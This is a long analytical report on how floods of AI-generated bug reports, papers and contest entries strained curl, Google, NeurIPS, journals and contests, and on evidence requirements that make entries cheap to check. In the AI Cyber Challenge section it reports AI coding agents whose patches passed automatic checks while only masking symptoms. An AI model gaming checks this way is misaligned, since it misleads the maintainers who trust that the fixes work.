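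In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that curl had signed up for, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five as security flaws (11%) and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one had the facts backwards and proposed a patch that would have created the flaw it described. Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem, although most overstated it. The project had also begun to demand more before calling something a low-severity flaw, which would have lowered the valid share even if the reports had been as good as before. An organiser who tracks the valid share needs to keep the definition of a valid report fixed, or at least note when it changes.

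### Other programmes that stopped

In March 2026 HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which it administers. The fund had run since 2012 and paid researchers more than $1.5 million, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). Of its payouts, 80% went to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. That split makes less sense once AI has made flaws easier to find, and HackerOne said it was considering more effective ways to handle open-source security. In his *Daniel's week* email of 11 April 2026, Stenberg linked the pause to the growing number of decent reports. If he is right, the fund's main problem was that projects were getting more valid reports than they could fix, which a better filter would not have solved.

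Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, suspended its bounty in April 2026. It cited a "massive increase of low-quality reports" and hoped to resume once it could filter them, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*. The same kind of plausible but worthless reports had led curl to stop paying bounties. The article traces such reports to beginners, to established researchers misled by their AI agents, and to skilled developers whose systems scan code and submit reports automatically. A warning about careless use of AI might influence the first two groups, but it is unlikely to deter developers who have decided that submitting reports in bulk is profitable.

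Google runs a bounty for flaws in its own open-source software, such as the programming language Go. In March 2026 it complained of reports that described impossible ways to trigger a flaw, or flaws with little effect on security, and began to demand stronger proof for some of them, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google still accepts reports about the supply chain (the systems that build and distribute the software) and still pays for patches that improve security.

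Google's flood, too, consisted mainly of worthless reports. It came months after curl's reports had improved, so better tools had not made bad reports disappear everywhere. The obvious difference is that Google was still paying. That fits Stenberg's suspicion about money, but the evidence is weak because the two programmes cover different code and may count different things as valid. Keverenge (2026) points out in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had spent much of the year praising AI for finding bugs. That praise is compatible with the flood, because a company that runs an AI tool on its own code can discard bad findings before anyone else sees them, while people who submit reports to a bounty can leave much of that work to the recipient.

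The maintainers of Linux, the operating system kernel, have had all three kinds of flood. In autumn 2026 they described themselves as "completely overwhelmed" by a record of about 2,000 vulnerabilities per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*. False AI-generated reports had also contributed to a decision to drop some old network drivers. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, has complained about duplicates from people who run the same tools on the same code. These duplicates can be hard to spot, because each AI-written report describes the flaw differently and at length. curl's team gets them too, and Stenberg warns reporters that the project may have already seen their finding seven times.

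Intel also suspended its bounty, which had paid up to $100,000 per flaw. The company has not confirmed that AI reports were the reason, so the suspension is weak evidence about how such reports affect bounties.

### What the platforms' figures can show

Bugcrowd said that submissions to its platform more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and that most of them were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. curl's reports improved in the same month. The two accounts don't conflict, since Bugcrowd covers many paying clients and curl is one project that had stopped paying. But three weeks is a short period, and without a starting number an organiser can't work out how many hours of judging to plan for.

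An average across a whole platform can mislead. In HackerOne's comparison for curl, most of the open-source programmes had no flood during the year that led to the end of curl's bounty. Somebody planning a similar bounty could have looked at the average and concluded that nothing was wrong.

Both companies also sell triage. Claims of a flood make that service more attractive, and claims that quality is holding up reassure clients who are thinking of closing their programmes, so the companies have a commercial interest in either message. The figures may still be accurate. An organiser should ask for the number of bug reports, the number confirmed and the definition of "valid", preferably for programmes similar to the planned one.

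People disagree most sharply about whether bounties are in trouble at all. Optimists argue that the share of valid reports can hold steady and that AI helps capable people write better ones, while maintainers describe exhaustion. Both were true at curl in 2026. The valid share was back at its old level and Stenberg praised the quality of the reports, but he also wrote that he might have to cut his working hours and that his wife had voiced concern about them for the first time.

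The reason is that judges' workload depends on the number of reports, even if the share that is valid stays the same. If 100 reports a year are 15% valid, the team must fix 15 flaws and rule out 85 reports. With 400 reports and the same valid share, it must fix 60 and rule out 340. A platform can hire more analysts and charge its clients for them, but curl's six volunteers can't. Stenberg had promised to keep serving paying customers during the July closure, but no company signed up for a support contract to get around it.

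### Costs beyond the judging hours

Maintainers who are overloaded with reports neglect unscheduled work. In his *Daniel's week* email of 5 June 2026, Stenberg mentioned apologising to curl's contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing many of their proposed changes. When the reports stopped in July, the maintainers went back to neglected code, documentation and proposals, and Stenberg called the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while. When a judge also does an organisation's most valuable work, the cost of judging includes the delay to that work as well as the judge's wage.

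Replies also slow down, and real flaws wait in the queue. On 15 September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was the third high-severity flaw the project had announced since 2021. If the same report had come on 1 July, when the reporting form was closed, it could have waited 33 days unless the researcher reached the team another way. Stenberg knew of no harm from the closure, but said when it ended that it was too early to be sure. Delay is riskier than it used to be because attackers can run the same AI tools on the same public code.

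Most teams also can't clear a backlog by having AI write the fixes. Researchers at the software company 1Password tested AI-written patches in August 2026 and found that 49% left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The results improved considerably when the researchers gave the AI proper background information. At curl, some patches submitted with the November reports were nearly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through an overlong report and write the fix themselves.

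The loss of skilled reporters could do more lasting damage. In the first five and a half years of curl's bounty, 27 people earned rewards for 69 flaws. Five of them accounted for 44, including 25 reported by Harry Sintonen. A bounty with hundreds of entrants may therefore get most of its value from a handful of people. These reporters have the most to lose from slow replies and hasty rejections, because their reports look much like plausible junk. Ending the rewards can also drive them away. Stenberg expected to lose some professional researchers that way and thought curl might have to accept it.

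The number of flaws found shows little sign of such a loss. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 flaws that year, nearly as many as in the bounty's almost seven years. But most were minor, and AI tools now find so many minor flaws that the total could rise even if every expert had left. To find out whether experts have left, an organiser would have to check whether the people who sent the best past entries are still sending any.

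Tired judges can also drive away honest newcomers. curl's policy was to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who sent AI slop. One such person told Stenberg that this had ruined their professional life. He thought this was an exaggeration and defended the practice, but the exchange reminded him that many of these people are ordinary users misled by an AI, and that some might learn from their mistake.

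### Recognising overload early

The earliest warning at curl was the drop in the share of reports that were valid. It had fallen to about 5% by July 2025, more than six months before the payments stopped. Curl's seven invalid reports in 16 hours, or its twelve in a week, would not have proved much on their own. Even if 15% of reports are valid, and each is independent of the others, there is a 32% chance that none of the next seven will be valid and a 14% chance that none of the next twelve will be. The last 50 reports are a better guide, because if 15% of reports were valid, the chance of finding two or fewer valid ones among 50 would be less than 2%.

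To see this, the organiser has to record every verdict from the start, and count worthless reports separately from duplicates and from findings that are true but minor. Stenberg complained that GitHub gave him no labels for marking slop and counting it later. The separate counts also show which kind of flood is under way, and so which remedy to try.

The waiting time matters as much as the verdicts. If 60 reports are open and the judges close 15 a week, a new report will wait about four weeks, and the wait will keep growing if more than 15 arrive each week. Peaks need a separate plan, since a team that copes with one report a day can still fall behind after a day with 18.

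Reports can start taking longer to reject before their number rises. One hint is that the reports get longer. Another is that judges postpone their other work, which an organiser will probably learn only by asking them.

The organiser of a prize with a deadline gets much less warning, because most entries arrive at the last minute. The organiser can take these measurements from an earlier round, or ask for a short version of each entry some weeks before the full entries are due and judge a sample of those in the meantime.

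## What happened to conferences, journals and juried contests

Academic conferences have deadlines, as most prizes do, and the large ones publish how many papers they receive. NeurIPS has also twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews the papers.

### The growth in papers

NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021, 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei's *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). ICLR seems likely to receive more than 60,000 for its 2027 conference.

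AI tools did not start this growth. NeurIPS had 1,678 submissions in 2014, according to Cortes and Lawrence's *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Submissions then rose by an average of 27% a year up to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and by 24% a year from 2021 to 2025. Interest in machine learning was growing throughout. The 42% jump in 2026 is larger, but the totals can't show how much of it comes from AI-written papers and how much from a growing field.

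Arbuzov and colleagues convert papers into hours by assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. With the same assumptions for every conference, the load is:

| Conference | Papers | Reviews | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 27,000 | 55,000 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 65,000 | 129,000 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | 92,000 | 184,000 |
| ICLR 2027 (projected) | 60,000 | 180,000 | 360,000 |

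Three reviews per paper is realistic. In 2021, 99.7% of NeurIPS submissions had at least three by the time authors saw their reviews, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues' *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Two hours per review is a working figure, and if a proper review takes four, the 2026 conference needed 368,000 hours. The estimate leaves out the area chairs' work and the discussion after the reviews, but it overcounts a little because some papers drop out before review.

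NeurIPS had a little over 8,000 reviewers in 2021, who wrote about 3.4 reviews each. At that load it would have needed roughly 27,000 reviewers in 2026, and an ICLR with 60,000 papers would need about 53,000. Conferences ask authors to review in return for submitting, but about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review. Some, including ICLR, now also limit how many papers each author can submit.

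Conferences have an advantage over prizes because they can accept more papers as submissions grow. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its papers however many arrive, so it spends about 24 hours of reviewing per accepted paper, much as it did in 2021. If entries triple for a prize with a fixed ten awards, the judging hours per award triple too.

### What one journal found in its own records

Journals have no deadline, so submissions arrive continuously, as bug reports do. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined all 6,957 first submissions to Organization Science, a management journal, from January 2021 to February 2026. The journal received 42% more papers between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The earlier period includes the first year after ChatGPT's release, so a comparison with the years before the release might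 show a larger rise.

To measure AI writing, they ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector that gives a score from 0% for human text to 100% for AI text. The score combines the detector's confidence that AI was involved with its estimate of how much of the text AI produced, so an abstract scoring 70% isn't necessarily 70% AI-written. Nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT scored as human. An independent test of an earlier version of Pangram found that it wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts.

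An abstract's AI-detection score is an imperfect guide to AI use in the whole paper. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, those with high-scoring abstracts had AI text in every section, but so did some with low-scoring abstracts. The detector also can't identify AI use in analysis or code.

After ChatGPT's release, the number of papers with little or no AI text fell, while the number with more AI text grew by enough to account for the whole 42% rise in submissions. This doesn't prove that AI caused all of the extra submissions, because some authors would have submitted anyway and changed only how they wrote.

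Incentives seem to have mattered as well. Gartenberg and colleagues used a rough measure of incentives: whether a business school had published more in listed journals after a 2005 ranking began counting those articles. After ChatGPT arrived, the schools that had done so increased their AI-assisted submissions more than comparable schools did.

Editors at the journal first decide whether a paper deserves outside review. The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

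| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Editors rejected without review | Editors invited a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors rejected without review 62% of papers scoring above 30% and 43% of those scoring below it. The invitation rate for the highest-scoring group may be incomplete, because about a third of its papers that went to reviewers had no recorded rejection or invitation.

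Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors mostly judged these papers weak without recognising the text as AI-written. Papers with more AI text were harder to read by standard formulas, but that explained only part of the difference. Among papers by the same author, the AI score no longer had a statistically significant effect on the decision. Heavy AI use therefore seems to have been more common among authors whose papers would have done poorly anyway, and there is little evidence that it ruined good papers.

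A detector is a poor substitute for an editor. Rejecting every paper that scored above 70% would have removed only 10% of submissions, including 15 that the editors thought worth revising.

The editors' screening protected reviewers from most of the extra load. Editors sent out only 144 of the 473 highest-scoring papers for review, about 6% of all the papers they sent out. But somebody senior had to look at the other 329, and nobody checked how many of those were good papers the editors had misjudged.

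Some of the reviews were AI-written too. Gartenberg and colleagues scored 10,389 of them and found that AI text had increased since ChatGPT's release. Reviews with a lot of AI text were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. Organisers who pay judges can't assume that the judges do the work themselves.

Submissions have risen more sharply at other journals. At Transactions on Machine Learning Research they tripled in a year, and many people sent four to six papers within a week or two, according to Lawford's *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026). Several journals have since introduced caps or fees, and the preprint server arXiv now limits each submitter to two papers a month.

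Software that looks for copied text may miss the same study when it is submitted several times in different words. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a demonstration in which three differently worded manuscripts took about two hours each to generate, and all three stayed below the warning level for similarity to any single source.

### Two committees, the same papers

Many of the problems people now blame on overload existed before it. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme, picked about 10% of the submissions at random and split the reviewers into two groups, which judged those papers independently. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with about five times as many papers. The 2021 reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

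| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | 49% | 51% |

In 2021, the two committees gave the same verdict on 77% of papers, but each turned down about 51% of the papers the other accepted. Most of the agreement was on papers that neither accepted, including 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would have agreed on 65% of all papers and turned down 77% of each other's choices. The judging was clearly better than chance, but about half of the accepted list depended on which committee a paper got.

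Area chairs had marked the decisions on some of these papers as close calls, and counting those as agreement lowers the share of split verdicts from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous.

Few of the split verdicts came from one committee catching a fatal flaw. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had such a flaw. The conference rejected four of the 203 papers with split verdicts for that reason, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Most of the disagreement must have been about lesser faults or the value of the work, so software that checks proofs or reruns code would have settled few of these cases.

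The results for stricter selection are more worrying for an organiser with a handful of awards. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' markings to work out how often the committees would have disagreed if the conference had accepted more or fewer papers.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would turn down | The same figure for random choices |
|---|---|---|
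| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The bottom row covers papers chosen for special presentations. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. The committees also considered how widely a paper would appeal, which may be more subjective than quality. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate from the 2021 data that about a quarter of the list would have recurred if the conference had taken the papers with the highest average scores. That much overlap is still a weak basis for naming one entry the best.

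The committees' average scores for the same papers correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, which shows how much luck is involved. If the two committees' errors are independent and equally large, a paper is likely to keep only about 55–59% of its lead over the average in a second judging. To correct for luck as Smith and Winkler recommend, an organiser would move each average score a little over 40% of the way towards the mean.

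Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to reviewers' opinions. They split each 2014 score into three parts: one shared by all of the paper's reviewers, one reflecting how harsh the reviewer usually was, and one reflecting that reviewer's own view of the paper. After they corrected for harshness, the shared and personal parts were about equally large. Adjusting for strict and lenient judges therefore removes only a small share of the noise.

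It may be possible to estimate such noise without judging anything twice. *The Review Lottery* (2026) does so using ICLR review data from 2017 to 2025. With three reviewers per paper, its simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real ones at NeurIPS in 2021. Prize organizers who already collect several scores per entry could try the same approach, although their judges may disagree more or less than conference reviewers.

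Between the two experiments, submissions grew more than fivefold and the share of split verdicts fell from 26% to 23%. These figures don't show the decline in accuracy that Bergstrom and Gross's feedback loop would predict. However, the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate change, and NeurIPS had recruited thousands more reviewers by the second experiment. Both experiments took place before ChatGPT, so they provide a baseline but don't show whether verdicts in 2026 are better or worse.

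### Why agreement is not accuracy

Neither experiment could measure whether the accepted papers were the best ones, because nobody had an independent list of the right verdicts. If every paper has one right verdict, one of the committees was wrong each time they split. The 203 splits in 2021 would mean that at least 11.5% of all verdicts were wrong. The experiments set no upper limit on that share, because two committees can make the same mistake.

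In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, committees that accept whichever papers have the most references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Some disagreement can be useful when judges are fallible, because it keeps the same kind of good paper from being rejected every time.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a more realistic version, in which presentation as well as quality sways all reviewers. They assumed that presentation had half as much variance as quality, since nobody has measured how much presentation sways reviewers. A second committee then accepted 56% of the first committee's choices, up from about 50%. But papers that truly ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% got in only 66% of the time, down from 75%.

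Citations offer a rough outside check on reviewers' scores. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations to the 414 accepted papers they could trace and found almost no correlation with the scores (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, the correlation was 0.22, according to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021). They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

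That conclusion may be too harsh. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and any correlation is harder to see within a narrow range. Citations also miss some kinds of influence, such as adoption by industry. Still, the pattern suggests that an organiser can trust judges more to remove the weakest entries than to rank the strongest.

There may be no single correct ranking of papers. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which of two was better about a third of the time, even though they knew the work far better than its reviewers did.

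### Contests that could not tell who did the work

News reports about contests often conflate two problems. One is having more entries than the judges can read. The other is not knowing who made an entry, which can happen even when the judges can read them all.

The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, for unpublished fiction by writers from Commonwealth countries, drew 7,806 entries, according to The Free Press (2026). A team of readers and then a panel of five judges narrowed the field to 200, then 25 and finally five regional winners. If a story takes 15 minutes to read, reading every entry once takes about 1,950 hours, while a judge can read 200 stories in 50 hours. Dividing the work this way let the organisers finish, but it also meant that the first readers made most of the false rejections.

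After the winners were announced, one of the winning stories was alleged to be the work of an AI. If the accusation is true, experienced readers advanced an AI's story through every round. Even a false accusation is damaging, because the writer has to defend a genuine story and may have no way to prove who wrote it. Extra judging time would not have settled the question, because the judges had only the text to go on.

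The Atari Homebrew Awards honour new games that hobbyists make for old Atari consoles and computers. Their host, James Earl O'Brien, called off the ninth edition in November 2026. He said that some developers were releasing several games a week with AI, which made it hard to keep up and forced him to rethink how he decided which games qualified and how he judged them. Bailey reported for GamesRadar that O'Brien also wanted to reward only people who had coded their own games, but there was no standard way to measure how much of a game AI had made.

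Tom's Hardware's *Flood of AI-coded games cancels this year’s Atari Homebrew Awards* describes the options O'Brien considered. Banning AI would have excluded talented programmers who had used it only for minor chores. Accepting every entry would have made games that took months to program by hand compete with games made in a few days. He couldn't rely on developers to declare their use of AI, because some would not say even when he asked them repeatedly. He thought AI detectors were too unreliable, and feared that asking the public to identify offenders would lead to witch hunts.

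Authorship seems to have been the harder problem. A cap on entries per developer would have dealt with people who released a game every few days. The public voted in 27 categories in an earlier edition, according to AtariAge's *7th Annual Atari Homebrew Awards*, so the awards didn't depend on a small jury. But neither a cap nor more voters would have helped O'Brien determine who wrote the code. He has suspended the awards for this year and hopes to bring them back.

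Volume was hardly an issue at the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge, which school students entered alone or in teams of up to four. This year's edition is the last, according to its website (Australian STEM Video Game Challenge, 2026). The challenge received 354 games in 2025, according to Teacher magazine's *Students excel in video game development* (2025). The rules of the organiser, the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), allow one entry per team or solo entrant each year. They also require every participating school or club to supply at least one judge, so judging capacity should have grown with the number of schools.

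ACER's Cathy Zemaitis said it had become harder to judge what students had made themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Game Development Competition For Students Spectacularly Shuts Down Over AI Slop*. ACER gave no count of AI-made games, as Lifeboxset's *Un concurso de videojuegos termina después de 12 años por la IA* points out, though the IBTimes UK headline suggests there were many. The contest already required a design document and a recording of the game, plus the source code if judges could not see it on the platform. This evidence was more useful before AI could help with every part of it, when a student who could produce it all had probably done the work.

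How much it matters that AI made an entry depends on what the prize is for. The STEM challenge existed to teach students, so even a superb game was worthless to it if AI had made it. A literary prize for new writers has a similar problem, because it aims to find people who will go on writing. But a company that pays for reports of security flaws can fix a flaw whoever found it, and a sponsor who wants a faster algorithm can use one that an AI wrote. For these organisers, an AI detector would add nothing to a check of the result itself.

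Entry caps and extra judges help with volume, but the STEM challenge had both and still could not establish authorship. To check authorship, a contest that rewards skill could have finalists work under supervision or answer questions about their entries, once few enough contestants remain. First-round judges would still have to read every entry.

Some sponsors of research prizes want the result and also hope to fund its author's next project, so the author's own ability matters to them. They could pay for the result without asking who produced it, then interview the author before offering more money. Even a sponsor who cares only about results has to make sure that the winner did not steal the work.

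## Asking for entries that are cheap to check

An organiser can make entrants do part of the checking by requiring evidence that judges can test quickly. Judges then test that evidence instead of searching each claim for mistakes, and reject any entry that comes without it.

Spence's signals work only if they are much harder for weak entrants to produce than for strong ones. Polished writing no longer meets that condition, but some kinds of evidence still do. For example, nobody can write a working exploit for a security flaw that doesn't exist, though anyone can get a long report about one for a few dollars. A summary or a video is only somewhat harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one, so AI can close the gap.

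### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest evidence is a formal proof in a language such as Lean, which software can check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He worked with the company's Claude model and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day.

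Software did most of that work. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, all 175,187 modules of the library compiled, and several checking programs written separately from Lean's own accepted the result. People also had to confirm that the formal statement matched the accepted definition of the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker establishes only that the proof proves the theorem as written, and a slightly wrong definition could make that theorem trivial. A report from the Slovak news agency TASR, *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, adds that the checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof, which ruled out interference from malicious code in the source files.

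A prize organiser can avoid most of this work by writing the formal statement and publishing it with the call for entries. Experts then check the statement once instead of once per entry. For each entry, they only need to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and software can list the assumptions a proof uses.

Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is worth a reward or explain why it is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to keep discussing and explaining Alpöge's ideas, and he plans to study the proof further. The communities' confirmation of the proof also doesn't settle who gets the $1 million prize for the problem, because the Clay Mathematics Institute decides that separately.

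### Scores on hidden tests

An organiser can rank programs and predictions by their scores on secret test cases. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs, including curl. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the teams' code and the competition's records.

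The scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had written themselves, modelled on historical ones. Teams could submit four kinds of evidence:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that fixes it | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a code scanner's warning is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

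The points reflected how much developer time each item would save or waste. Later submissions were worth less, and those made at the last minute were worth half their full value.

The organisers could test most submissions by running them. They could check whether an input triggered the flaw, and whether a patched program built, passed its tests and no longer crashed on the inputs that had crashed it before. After one team's main scheduling computer crashed, its system produced only repeats, more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, which a human panel would have had to sort through.

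Much of the work had moved to the preparation before the contest, which took two years and involved over 100 organisations. The semifinal exposed a mistake in the rules, which gave a team credit for a patch only if its own system had found an input that triggered the flaw. This put systems that were good at fixing flaws but weak at finding them at a disadvantage. In the final, the organisers tested patches against the inputs from all the teams.

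Even demanding automatic checks let errors through. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents known software flaws to fix, along with inputs that triggered them. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, experts found that 20 of 53 from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%) were wrong. Some hid the symptom, for instance by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. One stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colours at their edges. The two sets of patches cost about $120 and $222 in AI fees, and reviewing each set took a person-week, or over 40 minutes per passing patch in a 40-hour week. An organiser should therefore have an expert read the leading entries before paying, however well they score.

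### Working proofs of concept

A bounty for unknown flaws has no planted answers, so the reporter has to supply the proof. The software platform GitHub tightened its rules in May 2026. Under its *Raising the bar*, a report needs a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker could achieve. A report is incomplete if the reporter claims a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing it. GitHub also wants only a short summary, the steps to reproduce the flaw with supporting evidence, and a statement of its impact, because padding makes the finding harder to see.

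Even when a report includes a proof of concept, GitHub's staff still have to decide whether the behaviour it demonstrates is a flaw and whether GitHub is responsible for it. Many reports correctly describe what happens when a user downloads a malicious project and runs its code, but GitHub regards trusting that project as the user's own decision.

The rule did not solve GitHub's problem. *Next chapter*, GitHub's follow-up announcement, describes a growing queue. For reports from 27 July, it lowers public rewards, adds a better-paid tier for proven researchers and sets limits on newcomers. GitHub did not say how many reports had working proofs, so the rule may have kept out bad reports while the number of good ones grew.

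The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, is more exact about the form the proof must take. For flaws in the software that runs the network, a reporter must supply either a small private test network, built with a tool called Kurtosis, on which the attack works from start to finish, or a reproducible test of how the software updates the blockchain's state. Tests of a single piece of code are not enough, because other parts of the network might block the attack. The foundation also refuses attacks that need impossible conditions, such as a network with no validators (the participants who confirm transactions). For flaws in a compiler, which translates source code into a form the blockchain can run, it asks for code that the compiler translates incorrectly and a comparison with a version that handles it correctly.

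The reviewer only has to confirm that the target is in scope, the severity is at least low and the proof is of the right type, and then run the proof. The foundation publishes these checks as guidance for AI agents, so a reporter's own agent can apply them before sending anything. The foundation warns on its submission form that it will not reply to reports without a clear proof. Reporters who send one also lose a small fee, which is burned.

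Apple built the test into its operating systems. Each time a device starts, the system picks random numbers and stores them in a part of memory that any program can read. Researchers demonstrate control over a vulnerable program by making it crash with one of these numbers in a processor register, or while it reads from, writes to or jumps to a random target address. Apple can tell from the crash log how much control the researcher achieved, which determines the reward. These "target flags" let Apple verify the result automatically and announce the award before it has a fix.

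Apple's engineers must still judge whether a real attacker could plausibly use the crash. Apple generally doesn't pay for certain common crashes, even if the researcher controlled some of the values involved. Reviewers also still had to reproduce reports by hand, according to HotHardware, and Apple capped the number of reports each researcher could have open. Other organisers can use the same idea by placing a harmless random value where only a successful attack could reach it.

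Running a stranger's code requires an isolated machine and a stated procedure. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems tried inputs only once and discarded valid findings. A bounty reviewer who tries a proof only once could also reject a valid one.

### Structured claims

If no program can test an entry, its format can at least make errors easier to find. The organiser can require entrants to state each main claim in one sentence, next to the evidence for it and the result that would disprove it. Judges then don't have to search for the claims, but they still have to assess the substance, because AI can fill in any form and a complete entry is no sign of quality.

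Judges can also check a random sample of an entry's claims. If three of an entry's ten claims are false, a judge who checks three at random has a 71% chance of finding at least one false one. If the rules disqualify an entry for a false main claim, the judge can stop after finding one. With only one false claim among the ten, the chance of finding it falls to 30%, so spot checks are much better at removing careless entries than at confirming that an entry is sound.

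Length limits work similarly. The theoretical computer science conference STOC requires authors to present a paper's merits within its first twelve pages, and the committee reads the rest at its discretion. It may reject a paper without full review if the presentation is too unclear, so authors have to make their argument clear.

### Explanations by the author

STOC also tests whether authors understand their papers. Its *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI now lets people produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five papers, required real names, and made all submissions public. Making submissions public discourages authors from sending unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI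 tools without breaching confidentiality.

Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows authors to use AI to prepare the talk but not to deliver it. A paper without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

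The public list of STOC submissions had 1,665 papers in early November, about twice the usual number. That was before the video deadline, so fewer may have gone to review. Nobody knows how many would have arrived without the rules, but submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%. Even with a limit of five papers, submissions can still rise a lot if more people submit, or if those who used to send one paper now send three.

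A recorded talk also takes as long to watch as to give. Watching all 1,665 videos once, at 25 minutes each, would take about 694 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. STOC suggests using the videos mainly when reviewers suspect that an author doesn't understand an AI-written paper.

Lance Fortnow, a theorist who welcomed most of the rules, thinks the video will make it somewhat harder to generate papers from prompts. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), he judged that faking a video of an author would cost too much for now. That protection will weaken as video generation gets cheaper. He also worries that the videos will disadvantage people who aren't native English speakers and trigger reviewers' unconscious biases.

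Most importantly, a video tests the author's understanding, and an author can submit a good result without understanding it. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major theory conferences. STOC wants speakers who can answer questions, so it has a reason to reject such a paper if its author cannot explain it. A sponsor who needs only the theorem would lose a good entry by rejecting it for that reason.

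A live interview is harder to fake because judges can ask questions the entrant has no script for, but the judges have to be present for all of it. If two judges together interview 20 entrants for half an hour each, they spend 20 hours between them. That is practical for a shortlist but not for a first round.

### Making guesses lose money

Evidence requirements make bad entries quick to reject. A penalty gives entrants a reason not to send them. Suppose a valid entry earns *R*, an invalid one costs its sender *L*, and producing either costs *c*. An entry with probability *p* of being valid earns on average

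*pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*,

which is positive only if *p* is above (*L* + *c*)/(*R* + *L*). The table adds a $120 penalty to the earlier example of a $500 reward and a $5 production cost.

| Chance that the report is valid | Average gain, no penalty | Average gain, $120 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | −$119 |
| 5% | $20 | −$94 |
| 20% | $95 | −$1 |
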